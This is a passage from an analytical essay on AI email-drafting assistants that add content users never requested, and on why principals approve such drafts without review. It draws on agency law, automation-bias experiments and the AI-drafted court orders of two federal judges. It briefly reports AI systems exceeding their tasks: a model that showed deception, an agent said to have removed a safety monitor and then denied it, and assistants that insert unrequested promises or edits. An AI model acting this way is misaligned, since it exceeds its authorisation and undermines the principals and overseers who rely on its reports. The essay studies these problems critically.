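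OpenAI tested its models' compliance with the Spec and reported on its alignment blog that the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The tests use a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. For a model that scores 85, the share of drafts containing something the user did not want could therefore be much lower or higher than 15%, depending on which rules the model breaks and how often those rules matter in everyday writing. The GPT-5 models are no longer OpenAI's newest.

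In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The reports do not show that the model added promises to emails, but an assistant that drafts for someone needs to stay within its authorised task, and newer models are evidently not always better at this. The case also suggests that testing can keep such a model from the public if the developer is willing to delay a release.

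Abdulhai and colleagues asked a Claude Haiku model only to fix a student's grammar, but it made substantive edits of the kind described as too liberal in the constitution. If Anthropic trained that model before writing the January text, the result is not a fair test of the constitution, but it still shows how far a model's behaviour can be from the standard.

Rules that tell an assistant to notify the user also depend on the assistant reporting honestly what it did. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A drafting assistant that denied adding a discount would be easier to catch, because the user can still check the draft.

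## Approval without review

A principal can check a draft for additions, but nothing requires them to. They can press "send" without reading any of it, and the recipient can't tell whether they read it.

### Informed approval and rubber stamps

*Informed approval* is approval by a principal who knows the material details of the draft. A detail is material if knowing it could change whether the principal sends the text. For example, the principal must know that the email offers Dana 10 per cent off, but need not remember how it greets her. *Rubber-stamp approval* is approval by someone who has not done the review that other people think it certifies.

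Some approvals state exactly what the signer certifies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Judge Cronan, a federal judge in New York, requires lawyers to certify that they "personally reviewed the filing for accuracy". A lawyer who signs that without reading the filing has clearly rubber-stamped it. Clicking "send" on an email doesn't certify anything that specific, though most recipients would assume that the sender had at least read it.

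Reading a draft is not always enough for informed approval. Suppose the draft tells Dana that the survey data arrived late. A principal who collected the data knows whether this is true. A manager who didn't collect it may find the sentence plausible and assume that the assistant looked it up. If the manager doesn't know that the assistant guessed from two emails, they may approve the sentence without checking it.

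Approving a draft without reading it can be reasonable. A receptionist who has sent 300 appointment reminders from the same tool, each with only a name, a date and a time, has good reason to trust the next one, and patients don't assume that anyone studied it. Those reminders aren't a good reason to trust a letter about test results, even if the same tool writes it.

A principal who spot-checks drafts gives informed approval to the ones they read and gets some evidence about the rest, but is unlikely to find rare problems. If one draft in 200 contains an unwanted promise and the principal reads every tenth draft, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that they will see such a promise in the first 200 emails.

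*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. It is a fault in how someone oversees the system rather than a kind of approval. A complacent user may still read a particular email carefully, and even someone who is usually vigilant can send one unread when in a hurry.

### Ratification and the duty to read

The law has one rule that protects people who approve things in ignorance and another that mostly does not.

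Ratification is the approval of an unauthorised act after it has been done. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*, the act then has the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. Section 4.06 protects the principal by providing that a ratification does not bind someone who did not know the material facts and did not realise it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of the relevant events. A 1959 California decision, quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, requires the same knowledge whether the principal ratifies in words or by conduct.

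Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation that someone else took on for them if they know of it and accept its benefit. Suppose an employee buys a van for a bakery without authority and tells the owner about the van but not the five-year service contract that came with it. If the owner says "fine, keep it," that doesn't ratify the deal, because the owner doesn't know about the contract.

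A harsher legal rule, the duty to read, binds people to what they sign even if they haven't read it. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner had signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print. When the machine failed, an English court held her to the small print, which took away her remedy. American courts generally apply the same rule, with exceptions for fraud and for terms that the signer had no fair chance to notice. The rule exists because the other party sees only the signature and has to be able to rely on it.

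When the principal clicks "send", one rule suits their relationship with Dana and another suits their relationship with the assistant. Dana is in the same position as the company that sold the machine. She has an email from the principal offering her a discount, and she should not have to ask whether the principal read it. The reasoning behind ratification fits better between the principal and the assistant, because the assistant knows what it added and doesn't need protection if the principal didn't know.

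Ratification fits best when an agent has already sent the message and the principal hears of it afterwards. With an ordinary draft, the principal approves the message before it reaches Dana, so strictly there is no earlier act to ratify. But the idea that people cannot adopt what they don't know about still applies.

Section 4.06 also protects fewer people than it may seem to. Someone who sends an email knowing that they haven't read it accepts the risk of what it says. The rule protects the person who typed nine words, glanced at a short, tidy email and believed that it said what they had asked for. People probably overlook an added discount more often in this second way.

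### Two federal judges

In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each acknowledged that his staff had used AI in preparing a faulty order issued in his name.

Neals's opinion appeared on 30 June 2025 in a lawsuit by investors who accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. On 22 July a defence lawyer wrote to the court about errors in it. Grassley (2025), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Neals that the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made. It also quoted passages that were not in the decisions it cited, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* counts three cases with misstated outcomes and holdings. The Washington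 Times (2025) reports that, according to the lawyer, the opinion had been cited as precedent elsewhere by 22 July. Neals withdrew it on 23 July and issued a new one in August.

Wingate's order of 20 July temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. The order also quoted four phrases that are not in the law and relied on declarations from four people who, an appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist".

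The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, and the court replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date. On 1 August it refused to put the first version back on the public docket. The court called the mistakes "clerical" and said no further explanation was warranted, as Grassley (2025) complained to Wingate.

After Grassley wrote to both judges, Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research despite a chambers ban and without telling anyone. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesize public information from the docket. Both judges wrote that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual levels of review. The letters, dated a day apart and addressed to the same official, are less useful as independent accounts because they share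 several sentences almost word for word, including "It was a draft that should have never been docketed."

The intern and the clerk who used the tools were the first who failed to review the results. Neither letter mentions any checking by either of them. Neals had announced his ban only orally. Because the intern did not mention using ChatGPT, anyone who read the draft would have assumed its quotations came from ordinary research.

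Each draft should next have gone through the chambers' own review, which might have caught the errors. Both judges normally put opinions through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. Looking up the cited decisions would have exposed the false quotations in Neals's draft, and comparing the names with the case file would have exposed the extra plaintiffs in Wingate's, though a close reading of the prose alone might have missed both.

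Neither letter states who put the draft on the docket or whether the judge had read it. The Senate Judiciary Committee describes the judges as having "approved" the orders, and Arrington writes that Wingate signed his. If a judge signed a draft without reading it, the order was approved without review, but if a staff member posted it by mistake, nobody with the power to approve the order had done so, even though it looked approved. The parties could not tell which had happened and had to treat the order as the judge's either way.

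The errors were discovered because opposing lawyers read the orders closely. Grassley worried that a litigant who was poor or had no lawyer might never have exposed them. This safeguard is even weaker in email. Dana might question an accusation that her office sent the data late, but she has no reason to question a discount.

Wingate's chambers then failed a second time, after a specific warning. The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. Wingate's letter that October did not mention it. Perhaps the staff worked through the errors the state had listed and trusted everything else.

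In October 2026 the appeals court lifted Wingate's block on the law and ordered the case reassigned to another judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Wingate explained that "clerical" meant a failure to confirm information rather than a mistake in legal reasoning. But a clerical error is normally a slip in recording a decision, such as a wrong date. Declarations from four people are evidence for the decision, and a judge who hasn't checked that the declarations exist doesn't know how strong the case is.

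Both judges changed their procedures. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff to print each cited case from a legal database and attach it. The printing is a good idea because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and a missing printout is easy to notice. Neals put in writing the oral ban that the intern had already broken. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors said that courts would gain more by embracing the technology. Neither a ban nor a second reviewer helps much if a draft can still reach the docket unreviewed, and the letters don't describe anything that would physically prevent that.

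### How often people approve what AI tools propose

The most detailed records of approval come from coding assistants, many of which ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97 per cent of the tool's permission prompts. Anthropic inferred that many of them were clicking by reflex.

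Users may have approved prompts without reviewing them, but the 97 per cent approval rate doesn't show that they did, and Anthropic thinks most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 10 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of the 1,000, and someone who never looks approves 100 per cent. A user who approves 97 per cent rejects 30 prompts, which could include all 10 dangerous ones or none of them. A better measure of review is how often people reject the proposals they should reject.

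Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This shows that they don't say yes to everything, but it isn't clear that they review plans more carefully. People have preferences about many of the choices in a plan, and they may reject the plan just to ask for changes.

Measuring review directly requires planting a bad proposal and seeing whether people approve it. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers this way, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

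Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. Low stakes could explain a consistently low score, but they don't explain the decline as easily. The decline looks like habituation, unless the people who click fastest were also the most likely to get past 50 prompts.

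According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some time bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. This may be riskier than approving prompts without review, but it is less misleading, because anyone who looks at those settings can see that a person is not reviewing each command.

Like a plan, an email draft is readable prose about something the user cares about. But to someone who approves 40 drafts a day, it may come to feel more like a permission prompt.

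In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. Such a check can compare an action with the request. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the check stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control. A similar check might well catch an unrequested discount in an email about a deadline. But when the check lets a sentence through, the principal still hasn't approved that sentence and may not know it exists.

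### Whether approval authorises an addition

A developer whose assistant had offered Dana the discount might defend it like this:

1. The principal approved the draft.
2. The draft contained the discount.
3. Anyone who approves a draft approves everything in it.
4. So the principal authorised the discount.

The third step is reasonable as a claim about what Dana may rely on, which is roughly the duty to read, but it is wrong as a claim about what the principal wanted. Suppose an employee slips a family dinner into a page of travel expenses and the boss signs the page without reading it. The company may have trouble getting its money back, but the employee can't claim that the boss authorised the dinner.

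The developer could reply that the employee was dishonest, whereas the assistant put the discount in plain view. That difference makes the assistant less blameworthy, but it doesn't give the principal any more knowledge of the discount.

A better reply is that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes when it acts, and an assistant that waits for approval acts only after the principal clicks to approve the email. By then, perhaps it can reasonably believe that the principal wants everything in the email.

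Sometimes an assistant may treat a principal's approval of a draft as approval of what the assistant added. If the assistant adds a 10 per cent discount and the principal changes it to 5 per cent before sending, they have obviously read the offer and chosen to make it. The approval is also clear if the assistant mentioned the discount in a separate message and the principal answered "good idea". But if the principal approves a 300-word draft four seconds after it appears, they cannot have read it all, and an assistant that can see the timing has no good reason to think otherwise. Most cases are less clear. For example, a principal who corrects the spelling of a surname in the first line has read that line, but perhaps nothing below it.

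The principal may have been careless, which is a good reason for them to honour the discount, since Dana did nothing wrong. But their carelessness doesn't show that the assistant had permission, because someone who overlooks a sentence hasn't conveyed anything about it.

A principal who says they won't read the drafts knowingly accepts some risk, including clumsy phrasing and the occasional wrong guess about tone, but waives only their review of the drafts.

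If approving a draft always authorised everything in it, an assistant would gain authority as its user read less carefully. It could get permission for almost any sentence by placing it near the end of a long, fluent email and submitting the draft late in the afternoon, after 50 others that needed no changes.

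## Automation complacency and automation bias in reviewing drafts

A principal who sends Dana an unwanted discount may not have read the sentence offering it, or may have read it and assumed the assistant had a reason. Psychologists have studied similar failures since the early 1990s, mostly among people who supervise automated equipment in aircraft.

*Automation complacency* is checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, as when someone barely glances at an important email because the last 39 drafts were fine. *Automation bias* is relying on the system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. A person shows it if they read "The survey data reached us later than expected" in a draft and believe it without opening the inbox. The two overlap because a reviewer who doesn't look for evidence has none to weigh against the draft.

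Researchers also distinguish two mistakes people make with automated help. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. If an assistant usually warns the principal about weekend dates but once fails to, a principal who has stopped checking the calendar will make this error. A *commission error* is following the system when it is wrong, either without checking or despite contrary evidence. Approving the sentence about late survey data is a commission error if a message in the inbox shows that the data came on time.

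### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with a constant detection rate were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions that the routine missed.

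When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. So they missed failures in part because they had other things to do, not simply because the machine was reliable.

An AI drafting assistant probably seems equally reliable from one draft to the next, since its fluent emails look much alike, and most people approve drafts in between other work. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect that a user who sets aside ten minutes to read drafts will catch more unrequested additions than one who approves drafts during a meeting. Reading drafts may still be harder than monitoring gauges, even without distractions, because an email has no marked normal range to check against.

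*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which she and two colleagues compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each, keeping a symbol on a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these 40 that the aid could be wrong or miss things, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

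There were 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although a correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

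Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others. That is an improvement if all the events matter equally, but not if one of the aid's wrong instructions is to shut down a working engine. Judging a drafting assistant also depends on how serious the mistakes are, since it may save its user from many typing errors but occasionally take 10 per cent off an invoice.

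The students' mistakes do not seem to come from overrating the aid, since on average they believed it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. An email user who acknowledges that an assistant makes mistakes may therefore still behave as if checking were the assistant's job.

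Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People's accounts of how they review drafts may be equally unreliable.

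### Attention, experience and training

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained both effects mainly by attention. They argued that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and people attend to the tasks that will not get done without them. This fits the 1993 experiment, where the difference disappeared once people had nothing else to do. They also concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

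Experience may still help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
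|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more often than not. They were hardly better than the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was right. An experienced lawyer reviewing a draft contract may have a similar advantage over a trainee and still be prone to missing errors.

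The conclusion about training also needs qualifying. In a second experiment in her report, Skitka compared three ways of preparing 144 students for the same flying task. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second learned that they must. The third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the first group. Telling students that they must check made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. None of the three methods reduced omission errors.

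The published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same pattern. Training reduced one effect of automation bias by about a third, but even the best-prepared students followed more than two-fifths of the wrong instructions. The reminder to check the output in many AI products' small print is more like the "Verify" label than the training that worked. A warning such as "assistants sometimes add discounts, excuses and private news" might help more, though nobody in these experiments was reviewing prose.

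The students who worked in pairs made as many errors of both kinds as those who worked alone. This is discouraging if a second reader is supposed to catch what the first missed, as under Judge Wingate's requirement that a second law clerk review every draft. However, the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. A clerk whose only task is to look up each citation has a clearer job and fewer distractions.

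### When it is reasonable to check rarely

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the way researchers used the word "complacency". Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, and ought to look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Even a person who looks as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often than that.

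Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki as writing in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Such blame can distract investigators from a badly designed system. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that apparent complacency often results from complicated decisions under uncertainty, and that these decisions depend on the case, the person's skill and the design of the computer aid.

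In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, researchers tried to calculate the optimum that Moray's objection requires, by assigning costs to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best pattern of looking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Applying the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But these people became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have had the opposite effect. The result supports Moray only as far as the model's costs are realistic, since different costs could produce a different optimum.

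Moray's objection counts against calling a principal complacent just for sending an email without reading it. It does not show that leaving drafts unread is fine. If we define complacency by the error rate and the stakes, we accept his point but still need to work out how much reading they warrant.

A simple calculation gives a rough answer. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains a harmful addition, *q* the chance that the principal will catch the addition by reading, *L* the loss if it goes out, and *c* the cost of reading. Reading a draft prevents an average loss of *p* × *q* × *L*, so it pays when

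*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose Dana's invoice is for $5,000, so that an unwanted 10 per cent discount costs the principal $500. Suppose also that a careful reading catches such an addition 80 per cent of the time and takes a minute, which costs $1 if the principal's time is worth $60 an hour. Reading every draft is then worthwhile if *p*, the share of drafts that contain an addition this expensive, is greater than 1 ÷ (0.8 × 500), which is 0.25 per cent, or one draft in 400.

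The answer may be different for the receptionist who sends appointment reminders. If a mistake costs $10 and checking a reminder takes five seconds, or about eight cents of the receptionist's time, checking saves money only if more than about 1 per cent of the reminders contain a mistake. After 300 correct reminders from the same tool, the receptionist can reasonably doubt that the rate is that high.

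*p* is the hardest quantity to estimate, because principals learn about additions mainly by catching them. If they catch half, they will think the assistant makes half as many as it does. The loss is also easy to underestimate when someone else bears it. A caterer who considers only the cost of reprinting a menu will spend less time checking it than one who also considers the risk to a guest with a nut allergy.

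The formula leaves out some other benefits of reading. A principal who has read the email to Dana will also catch ordinary mistakes, and will know what it said when Dana calls about it. The principal can also skim a draft instead of reading it in full. Ten seconds spent looking for numbers, promises and personal details might catch most of the harmful additions in a sixth of the time, as long as the principal knows what to look for.

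The formula also implies that reading a draft is less worthwhile when the principal reads carelessly. If a tired principal would catch only one addition in ten, reading Dana's email is worthwhile only when *p* is above 2 per cent, eight times the earlier threshold. That principal would do better to leave the email until the morning, if it can wait.

### What checking costs doctors

Much of the evidence about the effort of checking drafts comes from doctors and nurses, because many health systems have tried using AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians rarely used the drafts and almost always needed to edit them before sending. The drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves.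 They did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

Researchers at New York University found that AI drafts cut clinicians' response times by about 20 seconds, but warned that reviewing and editing the drafts could cancel out the gain, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes a larger analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, led by Dartmouth researchers and presented in 2026. It found that the drafts did not consistently reduce clinicians' workload and sometimes added editing work.

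If a draft saves only 20 seconds, a clinician who spends an extra 30 seconds checking it would have been quicker writing the reply alone. Busy people therefore have a reason to cut back on the checking that would catch an unwanted addition. Writing the message oneself is sometimes more sensible than reading a draft carefully, but the formula leaves out this option because it compares reading a draft only with sending it unread.

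The heavy editing in the pilots suggests these clinicians were not just approving whatever they received, but it doesn't show how many harmful additions they overlooked. A clinician can shorten a long reply and change its greeting but still leave in a promise to call the patient on Friday.

### How people edit AI drafts

In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied people revising audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening in a video. Thirty people with no experience of this work each described five videos of about two minutes, writing one description from scratch and editing AI drafts for the other four. Two of those drafts came from a system that followed professional guidelines, and two from a model given only the instruction "describe the scene".

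People took about 14 minutes to edit one of the better drafts, compared with 31 minutes for a rougher draft and 38 minutes to write a description from scratch. By the researchers' measure, which combined wording, timing and other features, 93 per cent of the final descriptions based on better drafts came from the AI.

Some of what people kept was wrong. The draft for an origami lesson told the viewer to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft put a circle around the wrong part of a neuron, and two of 15 editors changed that description. Like the students with their accurate gauges, the editors had the evidence available, since they could replay the video as often as they liked. They did correct another mistake in the origami draft, about whether a fold was diagonal or horizontal.

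Editors also tended to miss what the AI drafts left out. In a cooking video, both kinds of draft omitted an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote their own description included it. Five of the eight who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six with the rougher draft did. These groups are very small, but the pattern resembles the omission errors in Skitka's experiment, where people without an aid missed far fewer events. The attention account would also explain why editors of the rougher draft did worse, since they had many other things to fix.

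Do and colleagues classified 719 deletions by the editor's reason for making them. Editors made 594 because another description nearby already covered the material, and only 19 because the material was untrue. These counts don't show how often editors caught false statements, because the researchers did not plant errors or count the untrue statements in the drafts. Repetition may have been the more common fault. But editors can also notice repetition just by reading the text, while finding a false statement means going back to the video.

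One mistake arose in much the same way as an unrequested addition to an email. The cooking draft described fritters "with chili sauce", although the video showed only a red sauce that nobody named. The system had taken the name from the video's YouTube description, which the editors could not see. One editor noticed the line but rewrote it to say that the fritters could be served with ketchup, which was also unsupported. The same can happen when an assistant explains a delay with something from the principal's inbox and the principal improves the explanation without asking where it came from.

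People can also keep a draft's wording when they revise the content around it. One participant added a missing action to a description of the film *Tangled* but kept calling its heroine, Rapunzel, "the woman", as the draft did. Editing a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the editor has considered everything in it.

In the other experiment, people accepted one suggestion at a time. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, gave 48 people up to 20 minutes to write a job cover letter. Whenever a participant pressed the tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had arranged for two of every five suggestions to contain a spelling or grammar mistake. Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, while the rest watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked.

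Rismani and colleagues expected the longer explanation to make people better at catching mistakes, but it seems to have had the opposite effect. People who watched it wrote letters with more errors for their length, accepted more of the faulty suggestions, and found the assistant easier to use. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made participants trust it too much.

The result may have other causes. One group watched a video twice as long, which may have left them less alert, and they were also more likely to answer wrongly when asked whether the assistant relied on AI. Only 42 per cent of them were native English speakers, compared with 67 per cent of the other group, though neither this difference nor its effect on the results was statistically significant. In a pilot study with eight people, those who had learned how the system worked accepted fewer faulty suggestions.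 It is too early to conclude that explaining the system makes people careless, but there is no sign here that an explanation is enough to make them check suggestions carefully.

Everyone in the main experiment noticed that the assistant made mistakes, but faulty suggestions still got into the letters. Some participants said they had accepted faulty suggestions and then fixed them, and others said they had avoided them. Nobody described leaving a mistake in. Like the pilots who shut down an engine, they may not have known that their behaviour differed from their account of it.

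Skitka's training worked better than this video, perhaps because it described the errors people make rather than how the machine works. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments are more than 25 years apart and used very different tasks. Still, five minutes of examples of unwanted promises may help someone learning to use an email assistant more than a lecture on language models would.

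### Whether additions are harder to catch than errors

Suppose the principal asked for a message telling Dana that the report will be two days late. A draft that says three days contradicts the request, but one that gives the right date and adds a discount does not. The added sentence is grammatical, polite and relevant to a late report, so a reader who checks only for errors may find nothing to object to. To catch it, the principal has to ask whether they wanted to say it at all.

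This is a good reason to suspect that additions are harder to catch than errors, but none of the experiments above tested it. The closest evidence, which is indirect, comes from the editors of audio descriptions. They often restored a conspicuous missing instruction when the draft was otherwise good, but nearly all of them failed to correct the wrong angle. This suggests that people catch what stands out and is easy to verify, and a plausible addition does not stand out.

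Some evidence also counts against the idea. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions most of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted them. A contradiction helps only people who look for it, so if people seldom compare a draft with the request, they may miss "three days" about as often as they miss the discount.

Principals also have an advantage that the students and editors lacked, because they know best what they meant to say. The editor of an origami lesson has to replay the video to check an angle, but a principal who reads "I have been ill this week" knows without looking anything up that they did not intend to tell Dana. The climate scientists likewise caught their assistant's invented cut-off date and overstated consensus, although both were plausible. They had the expertise to judge the text and expected other experts to read their report.

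Some additions are probably harder to catch than others. The illness should be the easiest of the five, because it is personal and startling. The discount includes a number, which attracts attention. The explanation about survey data may be harder to catch, particularly for a manager who did not handle the data. The apology may be the hardest, since people read past stock phrases like it in every email they receive. The note about Saturday looks like a helpful detail even when the date is wrong. This ranking is a guess, and it assumes that the principal reads the whole email.

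An experiment could settle much of this by having people write their own requests and then review drafts containing either a contradiction of the request or an addition to it, matched for length, position and consequences. Recording where people looked would show whether those who missed an addition had skipped the sentence or had read and accepted it. Prompting people to read the sentence could help those who skipped it, but those who read it and assumed the assistant knew best would need a reason to doubt it.

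Fluent prose might make either mistake more likely, because awkward sentences make a reader slow down and AI assistants seldom write them. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language from AI models increases automation bias, but notes that the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

### Forty drafts a day

Suppose a principal reviews 40 drafts every working day, 1 per cent of them contain a harmful addition, and the principal catches half of these. On average, one harmful addition then goes out every five working days.

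This principal is not necessarily complacent. If each harmful addition would cost $500 and each reading costs $1, reading prevents an average loss of $2.50 per draft, so it is well worth doing. Even so, 50 harmful additions still reach their recipients over a year of 250 working days. Reading carefully enough to catch 80 per cent of all harmful additions would prevent a further $1.50 of loss per draft, so it would be worth up to another minute and a half per draft. If it would take only 30 seconds more, the principal is reading too little by Moray's standard.

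The principal will find it hard to notice their own attention declining. If they start catching only one addition in ten, they will see one every 25 days instead of one every five. The assistant will seem to have improved, even though nine other additions will have gone out in those 25 days. If the principal then reads less, the assistant will seem better still. In Anthropic's test, coders blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which suggests that such a decline could happen within a day.

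An improvement in the assistant can increase the number of harmful additions that go out if the principal stops reading drafts as a result. Suppose that the rate of harmful additions falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the principal stops reading altogether. A principal who used to catch half of them is still better off, because one now goes out every 25 days instead of every five. But a principal who used to catch 95 per cent let one through only every 50 days, so the number that go out doubles.

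The careful principal would still be right, by the formula, to stop reading the drafts. Reading all 40 costs $40 a day, while sending them unread loses an average of $20 a day.

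## Authorship and accountability for words the signer did not choose

A principal who stops reading drafts, even for good reasons, will eventually hear from a recipient about a sentence they have never seen. They may truthfully reply that they didn't write it. Judging that excuse requires separating authorship from accountability, which usually go together. *Authorship* is having composed or chosen the content of a text. *Accountability* is having to answer for the text and bear its consequences.

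### When ghostwriting is acceptable

A politician who delivers a speechwriter's speech is accountable for all of it, even if they wrote very little of it. If the speech misstates the unemployment rate, few voters will accept that the speechwriter is to blame. Ghostwriting is familiar in political speeches and autobiographies. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) lists common reasons for it, including a lack of time, a lack of skill with words and the marketing value of a famous name.

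People generally accept ghostwriting when the signer knows what the text says and adopts it as their own. A chief executive who reads a letter to shareholders, rewrites one paragraph and signs it has adopted the letter, even though someone else drafted it. Shareholders would have more reason to complain if they learned that the executive had signed it without reading it, because the executive would not have adopted what it says.

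Signers sometimes need to do more than know and adopt the content. A student who buys an essay, studies it and agrees with every word is still cheating, because the essay is meant to show what the student can do. Medical journal criteria also require more than approval. As Draxler and colleagues summarise the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must have contributed significantly to the work, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and taken responsibility for it. An AI model can do some of the drafting but can't take responsibility.

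Dana has little reason to care who wrote an email to her about a late report, since it isn't a test of anyone's writing. She does need to know that the principal stands behind it. If the assistant adds a discount without telling the principal, the principal is accountable for a promise they neither wrote nor adopted. The usual defence of ghostwriting doesn't cover this, because it relies on the signer adopting the words.

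### Speaking through a proxy

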